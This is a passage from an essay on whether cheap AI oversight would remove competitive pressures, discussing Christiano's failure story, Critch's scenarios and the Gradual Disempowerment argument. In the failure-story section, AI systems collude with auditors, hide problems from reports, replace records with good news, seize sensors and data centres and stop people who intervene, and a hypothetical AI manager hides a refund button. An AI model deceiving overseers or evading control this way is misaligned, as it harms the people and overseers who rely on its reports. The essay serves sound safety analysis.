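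This arrangement is safe only if the manager chooses the right ten, which is again a matter of alignment. So Christiano is right that most of the cost would disappear if the alignment problem were solved. The remaining cost comes from the few decisions that people most want to make themselves. For example, if a rival can buy a chain of warehouses in an hour, a board that insists on a day to think will lose them.

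The board could let the manager predict its answer instead. That works for questions like those the board has answered before. On a new question, such as whether to close every shop and sell only online, the board may not know what it wants until its members have argued about it. If they stop meeting, they no longer form the wishes that the manager is supposed to follow.

Evidence from software companies fits both explanations. At the company that doubled its output, careful human review slowed changes down, and the company used it on a smaller share of changes even though AI review was available. Human delay seems to be the reason. In Anthropic's tests, however, the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so removing the human pause would have reduced protection very little.

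Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee oversight. Critch describes two countries that each tell officers to retaliate with full force if their detection system reports an attack. When one system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, the officers start the same war a fully automatic system would have started.

Another reader objected that Critch's stories assume an economy that always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for years, and customers may turn against a firm that automates too much. Under these conditions, a day's delay matters less, at least until faster rivals have had time to grow.

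### Oversight that judges only by results

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a society that invests heavily in oversight and still loses control. Christiano presented it as a case in which alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected.

AI systems run factories, investments and weapons development now too quickly for people to judge their plans, so people judge the results instead. Investors see their accounts grow, and the army sees that its cities are safe in war games. Then a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from the city still sound cheerful.

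People correct each of these faults by extending the test. If an investment turns out to be a fraud, they give the adviser a large penalty in training. If an audit was wrong, they use the corrected figures. They add cameras, satellites and a second set of auditors to check the first. The grocery chain would similarly penalise its AI manager whenever an inspection a year later found a hidden refund button. The manager might learn to be honest or to keep the trick hidden for longer than a year.

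In the story, the systems learn to prevent any problem from being reported. For a while, AI watchdogs explain which developments are dangerous. Eventually people can't tell real warnings from invented ones, because a watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find some. Nobody can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Finally, the machines seize the sensors and data centres and replace the records with ones that always show good news. People who try to intervene are stopped or killed.

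The story is useful here because all this oversight barely reduces competitiveness. People can tell when a proposed rule would weaken the country's economy, and they prefer rules that wouldn't. The oversight they get still fails because it measures only whether anything looks wrong, which is another proxy.

This doesn't refute the argument from cheap oversight, which assumes that the overseen system is really aligned. When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and takes actions even when it can easily tell that its operators wouldn't want them. People keep using these machines because no aligned alternative is as useful. The alignment tax is therefore very high even though the checks are cheap, and a firm or government that looked only at the cost of its checks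 could mistake the tax for zero.

Christiano thought that people would probably have longer to solve such problems in reality and would make much more progress. In his story, the world takes about three years to go from slightly strange to changing faster than anyone can follow. He thought a faster change would be much scarier and a slower one significantly less scary.

### An economy that no longer needs people

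In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and possibly to become unable to compete at all. But their main argument would apply even if oversight were free.

Some researchers argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages equal about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces this work, people lose much of their income and their power to refuse. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Each AI system might meet its own goals while the economy as a whole drifted away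 from what people want.

Suppose total income is 100. Workers earn 60, and the owners of companies and land receive 40. Well-aligned AI then does most of the work, total income rises to 300, and total wages fall to 10. The workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to about 3%. A grocery chain that caters to the customers who spend the most now has little reason to find out what the workers want to eat, even though its AI manager does exactly what the owners ask.

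Free oversight wouldn't stop chains from replacing human managers with AI, and might speed up the change. A chain that can't trust an AI manager keeps its human managers, but it has less reason to employ them if it can have a trustworthy AI manager at no extra cost.

Christiano's questions to Critch suggest the reply that the owners in the example are people, who would still control the proceeds if their AI systems were aligned with them. The danger would be that a few people hold nearly all the power, not that humanity loses control, and a government could tax the owners and share out the income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

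That is a serious objection to relying on redistribution, but redistribution might still work. Citizens who still had the vote when the change began could use it to secure their income and rights. They could also use aligned AI advisers to see where the change was leading.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People form movements, fight over new technology and change their minds. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing all withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expected arrival of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

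Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain how AI could weaken them. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, or how likely it would be to improve oversight. The response to the attack on Hugging Face supports him to some extent, since it led OpenAI to stop some of its training and improve its monitoring. But that harm was sudden and visible, and people may react less to a wage share that falls by two points a year.

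### Which pressures would remain?

If the alignment tax were zero, carelessness would no longer bring the competitive advantage that worried Christiano in 2017, but removing the tax would not by itself change what owners, investors and voters reward.

| Pressure on a firm | Effect of a zero tax | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To use an unaligned system because it is cheaper, more capable or ready sooner | Removes it | The overseen system is just as good |
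| To skip checks that would benefit the firm only slightly | Removes it | Any benefit exceeds a cost of zero |
| To drop human approval because it is slow | Weakens it | Fewer decisions need a person, but those still take time |
| To look good to investors and customers who can't judge the real work | Weakens it | They can check cheaply, if the firm gives them access |
| To profit from harm to other people | Leaves it alone, unless outsiders can find the harm and respond | An aligned system serves its owner |
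| To replace workers with AI | Leaves it alone or strengthens it | Trustworthy AI is a better substitute for people |

The argument therefore fails at its last step. Equal costs would remove the competitive disadvantage of overseeing AI well, but firms could still gain an advantage by overseeing it towards the wrong goal. In the grocery example, free oversight would save the refrigerators if the owners plan to keep the chain, but it wouldn't help a customer who wants a refund and can't find the refund button.

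Cheap oversight would make it easier for a government to help this customer. A law requiring a check on refunds that costs $2 million could ruin a small chain and drive up prices. If the check were free, the chain's only objection would be that it wants to keep money it would otherwise refund.
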